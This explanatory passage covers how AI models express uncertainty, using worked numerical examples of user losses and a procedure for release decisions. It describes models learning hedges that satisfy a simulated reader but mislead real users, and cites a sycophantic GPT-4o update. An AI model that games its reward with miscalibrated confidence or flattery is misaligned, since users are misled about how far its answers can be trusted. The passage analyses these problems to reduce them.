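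Training a model with a simulated reader can teach it phrases that work only on that reader. Suppose the simulated reader takes "I believe" to mean a 60% chance of being correct, real users take it to mean 85%, and 60% of such answers are correct. The training reward treats the phrase as perfectly calibrated. But users who lose 20 from an error and 6 from checking will accept these answers and lose 8 on average, 2 more than if they had checked. Band and colleagues note that their model mostly used percentages and other fairly unambiguous statements, which reduces this risk. If a model uses ordinary hedges, the developer should keep collecting data on how people interpret them and retrain the simulated reader on that data.

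Developers who choose the payoffs have a lot of influence over other people's decisions. A model trained to abstain below one fixed threshold suits only some users, as does any yes/no forecast. Training it to give probabilities avoids a single threshold, although the scoring rule still weights some users more than others. Developers could also vary the stated penalty during training, which would teach the model to respond when a user explains the stakes.

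Users may also leave for a rival that sounds more certain. Suppose users of a well-calibrated assistant lose 360 points per 100 questions, but 30% of them switch to an overconfident rival and lose 440, which makes the average loss 384. If a version with fewer hedges had users who lost 370, and only 5% of them switched, the average loss would be lower, at about 374. Evidence about such switching is thin, but people seem to accept numerical probabilities more readily than "I'm not sure", so a developer should try changing how the assistant expresses uncertainty before removing it.

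### Using ratings and decision scores in a release decision

A developer choosing which version of an assistant to release can first set limits on users' losses, then use ratings to choose among the versions that stay within them. This is safer than adding each version's average rating to its decision score. The two have no common unit, and with enough weight on ratings, a pleasant manner could outweigh any amount of harm.

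In this example, three versions of Assistant E give the same 100 answers and differ only in the confidence they state. An error counts as a loss of 20. The losses are calculated for users who follow the threshold rule, and the rater preferences are invented.

| Version states | Loss if a check costs 1.4 | Loss if a check costs 6 | Raters who like it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | 140 | 400 | 25% |
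| 95% or 50% | 176 | 360 | 45% |
| 90% or 65% | 140 | 360 | 30% |

A reasonable limit is that no group of users should do worse than if they ignored the stated confidence. Without it, users who lose little by checking could check everything and lose 140, and the others could accept everything and lose 400. The most popular version breaks this limit because the first group sees "95%" and skips checks worth making. Of the other two versions, the one that states 90% or 65% is at least as good for both groups. Ratings can then help the developer choose between wordings such as "90% likely" and "I'm fairly sure (90%)".

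For a real release, the developer should replace these calculated losses with results from a decision experiment, since actual users may misread the numbers or ignore them. The developer should also set the payoffs and limits before seeing any results, preferably with advice from people who would bear the losses. Otherwise, the developer could easily pick payoffs that favour the version with the best ratings. A limit set in advance would have made it harder for OpenAI to release its sycophantic GPT-4o update on the basis of trial users' reactions, if the company had also had a test for sycophancy.

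The limits shouldn't be so strict that they block every trade-off. If a new version saves users several minutes per question but slightly increases trivial errors, the developer can count the time saved in the payoffs.

If many people turn off the uncertainty display after release, even though it improves the decisions of those who keep it on, the developer should test shorter or clearer wording against the same limits.
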